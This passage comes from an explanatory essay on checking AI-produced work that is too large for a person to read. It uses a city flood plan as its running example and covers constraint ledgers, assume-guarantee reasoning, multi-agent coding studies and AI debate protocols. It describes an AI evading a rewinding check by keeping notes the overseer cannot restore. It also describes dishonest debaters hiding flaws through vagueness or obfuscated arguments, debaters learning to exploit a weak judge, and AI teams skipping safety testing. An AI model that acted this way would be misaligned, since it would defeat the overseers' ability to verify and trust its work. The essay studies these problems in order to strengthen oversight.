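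Rewinding also fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the overseer does not restore. An AI with access to the internet, or to a file on another computer, could record which places it had already been asked about. Guan and colleagues also treat saving and restoring as instantaneous, although restoring a large model takes some time.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They adapted a 2018 debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge is a small image classifier that sees only a few pixels. In the adapted version, the judge saw six pixels at a time and identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly.

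The procedure takes a proposed digit, such as 5, and shows the judge many random sets of six pixels from one image. If the judge sees a 5 in more than half of them, the procedure accepts the digit. Guan and colleagues varied the number of sets from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million. They used 50 images and set the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion.

The overseer's program consulted the judge a median of about 76 times at every size. At the largest size, that was 840,000 times fewer consultations than running the whole procedure would have needed. The median stayed the same because robustness did not change with size. A typical image tolerated about 30 per cent wrong answers from the judge.

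The check needed far more sets to save time than to save consultations. With 256 sets, checking the result took about 7,000 times as long as running the procedure. The check became faster only from about seven million sets, and at 67 million it took about an eighth of the time. The AI's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as running the procedure. These comparisons understate the protocol's benefit, though, because Guan and colleagues had worked out the judge's answers in advance, so each consultation was only a lookup. If every answer took an engineer five minutes, making 76 consultations instead of 256 would save 15 hours.

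A more serious limitation, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a majority vote doesn't need the protocol. The overseer could show the judge about 76 random sets and estimate the majority without the AI's help. The protocol becomes useful for procedures like the route planner, which process the answers further or use them to choose new questions, but the experiment did not include one. Guan and colleagues also chose images that, with 256 sets, already tolerated at least one wrong answer in eight. They could calculate this tolerance exactly because they had every answer, but a real overseer would not have them all.

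The experiment does show that the protocol is practical to run. In a second test, Guan and colleagues applied rewinding to a large batch of ordinary calculations that need no judge. Producing the proof for a record of about 17 billion bits took 10.6 seconds on one processor core, compared with 19.8 seconds for a leading cryptographic system built on the same underlying proof.

### Which of the city's constraints qualify

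An integration check consists of judgements and a rule that combines them, and the objection applies differently to each. If someone has written the rule as a program, the overseer can confirm that the AI followed it without repeating the calculation, however long it is. The overseer's computer still has to read the city plan, because the checking time grows with the length of the input, but the official doesn't. Premise 4 is then false of this part of the check. The official can sample the judgements, however, only if no single judgement or small group of them can decide the result.

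Three of the city's constraints need hardly any judgement once the plans state the facts in a standard form. A program can add up the costs, compare the thresholds and sort the ambulances, and the official can check its work exactly. A single double-booked ambulance is enough to fail the plan, but that isn't a problem here because the encoding exposes errors such as a false step in sorting the list.

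The official has to use judgement again if they doubt the entries themselves. For the budget, checking a sample can be enough if the stated total is far enough below the $50 million limit. Suppose the stated total is $44 million, and the city is sure that no district has understated its cost by more than $500,000. The true total can reach $50 million only if at least 12 of the hundred costs are too low. Checking 24 random costs would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If the stated total were $49.9 million, a single understated cost could push the true total over the limit, so the official would have to check every cost.

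The ambulance plans have no such margin for error. If the plan for District 62 uses Ambulance 9 but leaves it off its list, the program will sort the lists correctly and still miss any conflict over that ambulance. One missing entry is enough to hide a conflict, so checking only a sample of the plans offers little protection.

Fairness was the hardest of the four constraints to compute, but it may be the best suited to sampling. The city could ask residents 10,000 questions about whether one household's wait is reasonable compared with another's, and call the plan fair if 90 per cent of the answers are yes. A few mistaken or false answers would rarely change that result. But a plan would also pass if it treated almost everyone well and left one patient on a ventilator without transport. Anyone who thinks one such case makes the whole plan unfair is again treating fairness as all-or-nothing.

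Neither approach works well for the clash over the north bridge. A program that checks costs, thresholds and ambulances will pass the plans for Districts 8 and 9 because nobody wrote a rule about lanes, and the proof that it ran correctly will still be sound. The official could also ask an engineer, for each of the 4,950 pairs of plans, whether the two clash in any way. But catching this clash would then depend on the answer about Districts 8 and 9, and a sample of 66 pairs has a 1.3 per cent chance of including that answer.

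## Keeping a ledger of shared constraints

The city could also settle shared decisions before any branch starts work and record them in a constraint ledger, a list of decisions and limits that every branch must respect. If the ledger sets the evacuation threshold at 4 metres, the branches for Districts 40 and 41 don't have to guess each other's choice.

A ledger records the decisions that several branches share. Some are settled before the split, and others come up during the work, for instance when the branch for District 8 turns out to need every lane of the north bridge. Checkers then judge each finished plan against the ledger.

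Suppose the city's ledger has 20 entries of about 25 words each, or 500 words in all. Checking 100 plans against 20 entries takes 2,000 checks, but each check involves only one district's plan. A helper can therefore do all 20 checks for a district by reading the ledger and that district's plan, 1,500 words in total. The official reads the 20 entries and still has time to read four complete district plans.

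In total, the helpers read 150,000 words, while comparing every pair of plans would require reading 9.9 million. Revisions also take less work. If the branch for District 40 rewrites its plan, a helper repeats 20 checks on that plan without rereading the other 99. But if the city changes an entry, someone has to check all hundred plans against the new version.

### Turning a constraint into an entry

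A helper can only use an entry that applies to one plan at a time. The evacuation threshold already does. The $50 million budget doesn't, because no single district could exceed it, so the city has to divide it up. If every district stays within an allowance of $500,000, the total can't go over $50 million.

This is stricter than the original constraint. A low-lying district might need $900,000 while its neighbour on the hill needs only $100,000. Together they cost no more than two allowances, but the low-lying district fails its check. The city could set different allowances, but setting them well requires knowing roughly what each district needs, and finding that out was part of the branches' task.

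For the ambulances, the city can add a table that assigns each one to a single district. A program can confirm that no ambulance appears twice, and each branch then has to use only its own. The city also loses some flexibility here, unless the table lets an ambulance move to another district after the first two hours.

Fairness still needs an agreed rule. If the city limits bus waits to three hours for every resident, the official can reject the six-hour wait in District 75 without looking at the other districts. Choosing the rule is no easier than before, but the official only has to judge one sentence once, without first reading a hundred plans.

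### Compliance and completeness

The 2,000 checks can show whether the branches comply with the ledger, because compliance can be checked locally, but they can't show whether the ledger includes every constraint that matters.

If no entry mentions bridges, all 2,000 checks give the same results whether District 9 sends its rescue vehicles over the north bridge or the south bridge. The official therefore can't tell from a perfect score whether those vehicles will meet the traffic leaving District 8.

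Evidence that the ledger is complete has to come from somewhere else. The city could ask two teams to draw up ledgers separately. Suppose each team lists 20 constraints and only ten appear on both lists. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that there are about 40 constraints in all. The two lists contain 30 between them, so about ten are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious constraints and overlook the same obscure ones.

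### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Even a correct entry is no use if nobody checks that people follow it. NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 as a weather satellite for Mars. Engineers at Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft from Denver, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. The orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that control which way it points. Ground software then recorded the size of each push in a file for the navigators.

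The two groups had an interface specification, which is a ledger for the data that passes between programs. It required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the ground software used pound-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each push by a factor of 4.45. They aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on the first approach. When they later redid the calculation with the right units, they got 57 kilometres. Engineers had thought the orbiter could not survive below 80 kilometres. NASA lost contact with the orbiter on 23 September 1999.

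The specification was clear and covered the exact point that went wrong. Checking one file against one line would have exposed the mistake, but neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly (NASA, 2009). After the loss, the investigators recommended auditing all the data the two groups exchanged for a second spacecraft, which was already on its way to Mars.

Sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar panels, so the engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft through 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect. They later decided that the turns were unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators. Without the turns, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and every firing added to the error. A ledger that people update only at the start of a project would not include a decision like this.

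The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Such a test might have fed in a thruster firing of known strength and compared the predicted path with the right answer. This would have been a small integration check, because the testers would have run the combined software without having to read it. NASA points to another easy check that nobody made. The orbiter calculated its own changes in velocity in the right units and sent them to Earth. Comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the error, but the navigators didn't learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

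The city's equivalent would be a drill. If District 9's rescue vehicles drove onto the north bridge while District 8 was leaving across it, everyone would see the clash, even if no ledger entry mentioned bridges. But a drill tests the plan against only one imagined flood, and the plan could still fail in another.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers have a formal version of the ledger. To prove that a system can never reach a bad state, they often use a program called a model checker, which can explore every state the system could be in. But the number of states multiplies with each added component, so ten components with ten states each can be in 10 billion combinations. *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, by Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, describes assume-guarantee reasoning, which researchers have long recommended as a way around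 this problem. Engineers check each component separately, under a stated assumption about what the other components will do, and then check that the others really do it.

For the north bridge, the two statements might be:

- District 8 will be empty within 40 minutes, provided that no vehicle enters the city over the north bridge during that time.
- District 9 will send no vehicle into the city over the north bridge during those 40 minutes.

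If both are true, District 8 will be empty in time. One helper can check the first by reading only the plan for District 8, and another can check the second by reading only the plan for District 9. The second check fails, which exposes the clash even though nobody has read the two plans together. In general, if component *M*<sub>1</sub> has property *P* whenever assumption *A* holds, and component *M*<sub>2</sub> always makes *A* true, then the two together have property *P*.

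The assumption has to be much shorter than the component it describes. Here, the assumption is one sentence and the plan is 1,000 words. If District 8's plan had depended on every detail of District 9's, the assumption would have been as long as District 9's plan, and splitting the task would have saved no work.

Circular assumptions can make separate checks misleading. Suppose District 8 promises to lend its boats to District 9 if District 9 lends its pumps, and District 9 promises to lend its pumps if District 8 lends its boats. Both districts can keep their promises by lending nothing. A helper who checks each promise separately will pass both, but neither district is guaranteed any help. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn engineers who use commercial model checkers that circularity can lead to unsound results.

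Some circular promises are safe. Suppose traffic from Districts 8 and 9 shares the bridge, and each district promises to stay in its own lanes for the next minute as long as the other has stayed in its lanes so far. Both start in the right lanes. If a vehicle ever strayed, there would be a first minute in which that happened. But both districts had stayed in their lanes until then, so both promises still applied and no vehicle could have strayed in that minute. The argument works because each promise depends only on what has already happened, whereas with the boats and pumps, each district is waiting for the other to act.

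### Whether the assumptions save work

Somebody has to come up with the assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the system. These modules were difficult to build by hand, so researchers had little evidence of how much effort the method saved.

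Once algorithms could generate assumptions automatically, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, could test systematically whether assume-guarantee reasoning handles larger systems than a check of the whole. For a set of systems and properties, they considered every way of dividing each system into two parts. A system with ten components has 511 such divisions. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks.

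It could do so in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues called the results discouraging. They had tried every two-way division, so a poor choice of split can't explain them, although dividing a system into more than two parts might have worked better.

Other results are more encouraging. One tool that learns assumptions cut time or memory by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on some systems, but did badly on others because the assumptions became too large. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) reported two case studies in which its method seemed more efficient than working on the whole system at once.

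The 2008 study also compared computing work, whereas the official's problem is that no person has time to read the whole plan. The study is a reason not to expect splitting the check to reduce the total work, but splitting it may still be worthwhile if the official then has only a few short assumptions to read.

Written assumptions can also make tests more informative. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu describe a technique that uses one correct run of an assembled system to predict failures in other possible runs without carrying them out. In the city, a drill might go smoothly only because District 9's vehicles happened to reach the bridge late. A helper who knows that District 8 needs the bridge to itself could see from the drill's log that the vehicles might collide next time.

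### How long the ledger has to be

The city's ledger is short because its entries are simple. Some constraints need longer entries, and researchers who study computer networks have worked out how long those entries must be.

*Proof labeling schemes*, by Korman, Kutten and Peleg, describes a network in which each computer sees only its own part of the network and the labels of its neighbours. An untrusted helper who sees the whole network writes the labels. The helper must be able to write labels that every computer accepts if the network has the required property, but at least one computer must object, whatever the helper writes, if the network lacks it. The labels are therefore a kind of ledger that local checks can fully verify, at least for one property defined in advance.

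Checking a total requires only a short label for each district, a few dozen bits long. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) explains how to count things across a network, and the same method works for the city's budget. The helper arranges the districts in a tree and labels each one with the total cost of that district and all those below it. Each district adds its own cost to the totals of the districts directly below it, and objects if the sum doesn't match its label. The root district also checks that the final total is under $50 million. The labels include the name of the root and each district's distance from it, so that the helper can't pass off some other arrangement as a tree.

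At the other extreme, a label may have to describe nearly the whole network. Suppose a city has two halves joined by one long road, and a rule requires both halves to have the same street layout. The rule is artificial, but *Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) uses a network like this to show how large labels can get.

The argument is much the same as for the vehicle lists. Suppose a city with layout X in both halves and a city with layout Y in both had the same labels along the middle of the road. Those labels could then be used in a third city, with X at one end and Y at the other, without anyone objecting. To prevent this, the helper needs different labels there for every possible layout.

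If each half has 100 junctions, a street could connect any of 4,950 pairs in each half. Counting layouts that differ only in how the junctions are numbered as the same, there are about 2<sup>4,425</sup> possible layouts of a half. The labels in the middle of the road must therefore contain about 4,425 bits. A complete list of which junctions are connected takes 4,950 bits, so the helper can hardly do better than write out the map.

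One method that always works is for the helper to give every place the same full map of the network. Each place checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map shows its own surroundings correctly, then works out the answer for itself. In a network with *n* places, each label needs on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> bits.

The radio channels are a more natural example. The helper can prove that three channels are enough by listing each district's channel, but may need labels nearly as long as the full map to prove that three are too few.

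| Claim about a network with *n* places | Size of each label |
|---|---|
| Three channels are enough for neighbours to differ | 2 bits |
| Exactly *k* places have some feature | Order of log *n* bits |
| Three channels are not enough | At least order of *n*<sup>2</sup>/log *n* bits |
| Two halves joined by a road are identical | Order of *n*<sup>2</sup> bits |

*Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) shows that for every size between log *n* and *n*<sup>2</sup>, some property needs labels of about that size. Korman and colleagues found that checking a property this way can take more communication than computing the answer from scratch. *Quantum Advantage in Local Certification of Graph Properties* (2026) proves that symmetry needs labels of order *n*<sup>2</sup> even when the computers make random choices in a single round of messages, and that this bound falls only in proportion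 to the number of rounds.

These are worst cases for networks in which any two places may be linked. On a real city map, each district borders only a few others, so even a complete description of the borders is short. But the results show that the ledger can bring back premise 4, because even an exactly stated rule that every branch can check locally may need an entry about as long as a description of the whole.

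Labels can be much shorter when someone has the chance to object to them. In *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016), a second party may challenge the first party's labels, and the first may then answer. Labels of order log *n* bits are then enough to verify symmetry.

### Shared design documents at Cursor

Teams of AI agents now use ledgers on large programming jobs. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tested such a team in July 2026. An earlier team of its agents had built a web browser that fell far short of polished software. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor asked two versions of its agent system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents had the 835-page manual but not the original code, its tests or internet access. In both versions, planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code.

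The old system often suffered from what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners who don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two parts of the job settle the same question. They record these decisions in shared design documents. Any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks that reference. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges their documents, and the change reaches the dependent code through the references.

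The Orbiter's engineers had no such references, and programmers could write the ground software without opening the specification. A compiler can check that a reference points to a real document, but not that the code does what the document requires.

The differences between the two systems were large. The conflict figures below come from runs in which every agent used Grok 4.5. The code-size figures come from runs with Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model as the worker.

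| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting edits | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code in the finished database engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The old system's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language for querying databases. Cursor stopped that run before the end of its second hour. Both Fable 5 runs eventually passed every query in a large test suite that the agents never saw, but the old system needed more than six times as much code.

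Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the ledger, because Cursor changed many things at once. The new system also had its own version control software, a neutral agent for settling conflicting edits, a way to break up files that had grown too large, and several kinds of review. Lin suspects the reviews contributed a lot to code quality. To isolate the effect of the design documents, Cursor would have to run the new system again without them. Cursor was also reporting on its own product.

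The hidden tests also mattered because they checked the assembled database against millions of queries with known answers, so they could reveal a fault that nobody had anticipated in a design document. The city has no such set of correct answers for its emergency plan.

### Ledgers that grow

A ledger grows as it records new decisions. In February 2026, a programmer set six agents to work on a smaller database modelled on SQLite. They shared notes and a progress file, which the programmer considered an essential part of the system. But the progress file reached 490 lines, and the programmer called the documentation as a whole enormous. At ten words a line, the progress file alone would take up nearly all of the official's 5,000 words. Of the 154 changes the agents submitted, 84 only claimed or released tasks. Another agent was supposed to clear up duplicated work, but it ran only once, at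 the end, and stopped halfway.

The city's ledger could grow in the same way. If each branch adds just one 50-word entry, the ledger goes from 500 words to 5,500, more than the official can read. Checking all the plans against its 120 entries then takes 12,000 checks. New entries may also contradict old ones, and 120 entries make 7,140 pairs to compare.

Cursor limits the length of one of its shared documents, a guide that every agent receives at the start and that the agents can edit. A similar limit would keep the city's ledger readable, but somebody would have to decide which entries to drop, and they might well drop the one about the north bridge.

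### A safety document and someone in charge

A published ledger doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the assembled work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of Claude models. In one task, a manager agent divided the work on medical software among eight coding agents. The software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

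Teams generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the combined program or to fix the problems they found. Having agents review each other's parts didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

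Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before splitting up the work, and share it with every coder. In other runs, the manager put one coder in charge of the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. The gains below are averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
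|---|---|
| Safety document | 15 percentage points |
| Safety lead | 26 percentage points |
| Both | 32 percentage points |
| Single agent | 24 percentage points |

The document helped less consistently than the lead, and in a different way. Teams with only the document were no more likely to test the combined program or discover that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious about their own part. That is useful when caution in every part makes the whole safer, as with sepsis. In the city plan, it could make things worse, because each branch might ask for extra boats and another ambulance.

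The safety lead's advantage came largely from testing the combined program and fixing its faults. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the document and the lead together were again the most reliable arrangement, but differences in testing and fixing explained less of the result. The study used only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

For the city, these results favour giving one agent both the ledger and the job of testing the assembled plan, with authority to change any district's part. That agent would do the integration check that the ledger was supposed to make unnecessary, but the ledger would still save it much of the work on thresholds, costs and ambulances, leaving more time to look for something like the north bridge.

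## Letting an opposing model point to the conflict

The safety lead in those teams looked for faults so that the team could fix them. In debate, a rival model looks for faults and wins by showing one to the overseer. Suppose one model, the defender, presents the finished city plan and claims that no ambulance serves two districts at once. A second model, the opponent, reads all 100,000 words and quotes two lines, one from the plan for District 17 and one from the plan for District 62, that both list Ambulance 9 for the first two hours of a flood. The official looks up both lines and refuses to sign.

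The opponent has made an integration check as large as premise 4 requires, but the official has read only about 20 words.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read in such a debate. One debater writes out every step of a long calculation, where each step combines two earlier results. The other debater either accepts the calculation or gives the number of one wrong step. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, that is log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the wrong step.

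### Following a wrong total down to one price

No two lines in the city plan contradict each other over the budget, so the opponent can't quote a conflicting pair, but it can still lead the official to a single false figure. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, the debater has to say how many there are up to 10, and claims five instead of four. The next round is about that claim, and it ends with the debater claiming that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge can easily see that this is false, because the only one is 7.

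Suppose the defender claims the city plan costs $49 million when it costs $56 million. The opponent asks for the cost of each half of the city. If the two figures add up to $49 million, at least one is too low, and the opponent asks the defender to split that one again. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about one district. The defender says District 23 costs $400,000. The official opens that district's plan and finds a price of $560,000.

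### Questioning a copy of the defender

Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, it doesn't displace more water. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

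Their remedy was cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If copies always give the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the inconsistency. The judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes. The rewinding protocol relies on the same lack of memory.

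In the city example, cross-examination could expose a choice that the plans leave unstated. The defender claims that the plans for Districts 8 and 9 both work. The opponent asks one copy of the defender, assigned to defend District 8's 40-minute evacuation, how many of the north bridge's four lanes carry traffic out of the city. It asks another copy, assigned to defend District 9's rescue times, how many lanes carry vehicles in. If the answers are "four" and "one", the plans together need five lanes, and the official has evidence of a conflict that neither plan contained. If both copies say that three lanes lead out and one leads in, the opponent can challenge the 40-minute figure instead.

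The opponent still has to think to ask about the bridge. The rules also allowed a debater to ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge any one of the answers, so an honest but careless defender could look inconsistent because of one slip.

### What the opponent's silence is worth

When the opponent reports nothing, the official can safely conclude that the plan is sound only if the opponent can find any fault there is, has a reason to report it, and can back the report with a witness that the official will recognise as showing a fault. Barnes and colleagues used a similar rule, under which judges were to assume an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

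Suppose each of these holds 90 per cent of the time. The official then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the faulty plans. If half of all plans are faulty and the opponent never raises a false alarm, about one in five of the plans the official signs will be faulty.

Irving and colleagues gave the opponent a reason to report faults by making debate a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. But a debater wins by persuading the judge, whether or not the fault is real. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

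The fault can be hard to find even when it is only a contradiction between two sentences. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models on documents with such contradictions, for instance about whether someone donated a kidney. In one setting, GPT-4o flagged 79 per cent of the contradictory documents, and 28 per cent of its alarms were false. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably do better.

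Real contradictions can also be hard to tell from false alarms without some context. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for contradictions. For each suspected contradiction, it explains specialist terms and shows the user background that helps clarify what the sentences mean.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison runs, the judge heard only from the proposer. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage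 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as without the critic.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. These critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked less themselves when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. An official could make the same mistake by assuming that the opponent has done the checking.

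The critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented faults. In these experiments, then, an objection was better evidence than approval, which is a problem for an official who has to rely on a critic's silence. A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might also reveal inconsistencies between sections of a document, but they did not test this.

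Carro and colleagues studied whether judges recognise the truth when a debater presents it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Across all the experiments, 507 people served as judges. They chose a statement before and after the debate. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

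| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. Weighing rival claims about unfamiliar science is much harder than looking up Ambulance 9 in two lists, so these figures are more relevant to disputes over fairness than to double bookings.

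### Faults that neither model can find

Sometimes both debaters know that a conclusion is wrong but neither can say where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a 2020 follow-up.

A mathematical example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has no factor above *X*. One of these must be false, but an opponent who can't find the factors doesn't know which to attack. The opponent can only guess, however many times the debater splits the claims again.

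In the city, a dishonest defender might claim that everyone can leave within six hours and support this with 10,000 small steps about traffic at each junction. Both models may know from past floods that it takes nine hours. But if the opponent can't find the wrong step, it can only tell the official that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument of the same length. The official can check a few steps, but those steps will almost certainly be right whether or not the whole argument is correct.

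Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust arguments like the one about factors. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked much like honest ones. To build one, the debater repeatedly picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, several are likely to be false, and the debater can use them as premises to argue for almost anything.

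They had no solution. They concluded that an overseer can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is still small enough to search or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

This affects claims that depend on long chains of reasoning, such as how long an evacuation will take. It doesn't affect the double booking of ambulances, because any model that reads the vehicle lists can find it.

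### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way to limit this problem. Their main theorem contained an error, which Chen, Li and Xun later found and corrected. The corrected theorem is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

In this protocol, one model, the prover, makes an argument, and the opposing model, the estimator, judges how likely each part of it is to be true. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Similarly, a programmer reviewing code can often tell that a section probably contains a bug without knowing where it is.

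1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover predicts whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program draws a random set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply about the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
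5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with larger rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judgement about one small claim takes the place of the program's random draw.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign a probability of 100 per cent to one of the ten being false and 10 per cent to each being the false one, which is consistent with its estimate that the main claim is false. To score, the prover has to find a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong. But it will probably choose a true one, which the estimator rated 90 per cent likely to be true, so the error is only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next error will probably be only about 1 percentage point.

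An honest prover has the opposite problem. A dishonest estimator can make small errors about many subclaims that add up to a large error about the main claim. The theorem therefore requires a correct argument to be stable. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the main answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably a small one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies. To reverse the majority, someone would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. An error that certainly reverses the result therefore has to give each favourable study a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

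By contrast, the claim that no two district plans clash fails if any one of 4,950 pairs clashes, so ρ is 4,950. Even if the city plan is sound, the estimator can give a probability of 1 that exactly one pair clashes, with each pair equally likely to be the one. Its estimate for each pair is then off by only 1 in 4,950, but it wrongly concludes that the plan is certain to fail. The protocol is designed to reject the argument in such cases because it can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. An honest prover wins only if it can find another argument that is stable.

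The theorem also concerns average scores over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on this particular city plan. It shows that if each split has few subclaims, a good estimator exists that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the proof constructs this estimator using the correct answers, so a developer couldn't build it that way and would have to hope that training finds something similar. The theorem assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, and it doesn't show how many real questions have stable arguments.

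### Penalising arguments that depend on every part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to averages. In its protocol, the defender splits a claim and answers every subclaim. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues with one of the subclaims. The opponent doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because it picks the subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

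Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random will find an error about a quarter of the time. If the defender had said that 50 papers support the claim, one error could have reversed the result, and the opponent might have had to check all 50.

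Each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to a wrong answer, so a debate with *d* rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching the false claim. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 970,299 claims.

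Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask. For the city plan, this means that someone has to examine essentially all 4,950 pairs, as with spot-checks. The bound applies to the opponent's and overseer's questions combined, so it is consistent with the ambulance example, where the opponent examined everything and the official read two lines. That arrangement spares people the work if the opponent can recognize a clash by itself, but not if it has to ask an engineer about each pair.

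### Unfairness spread over many districts

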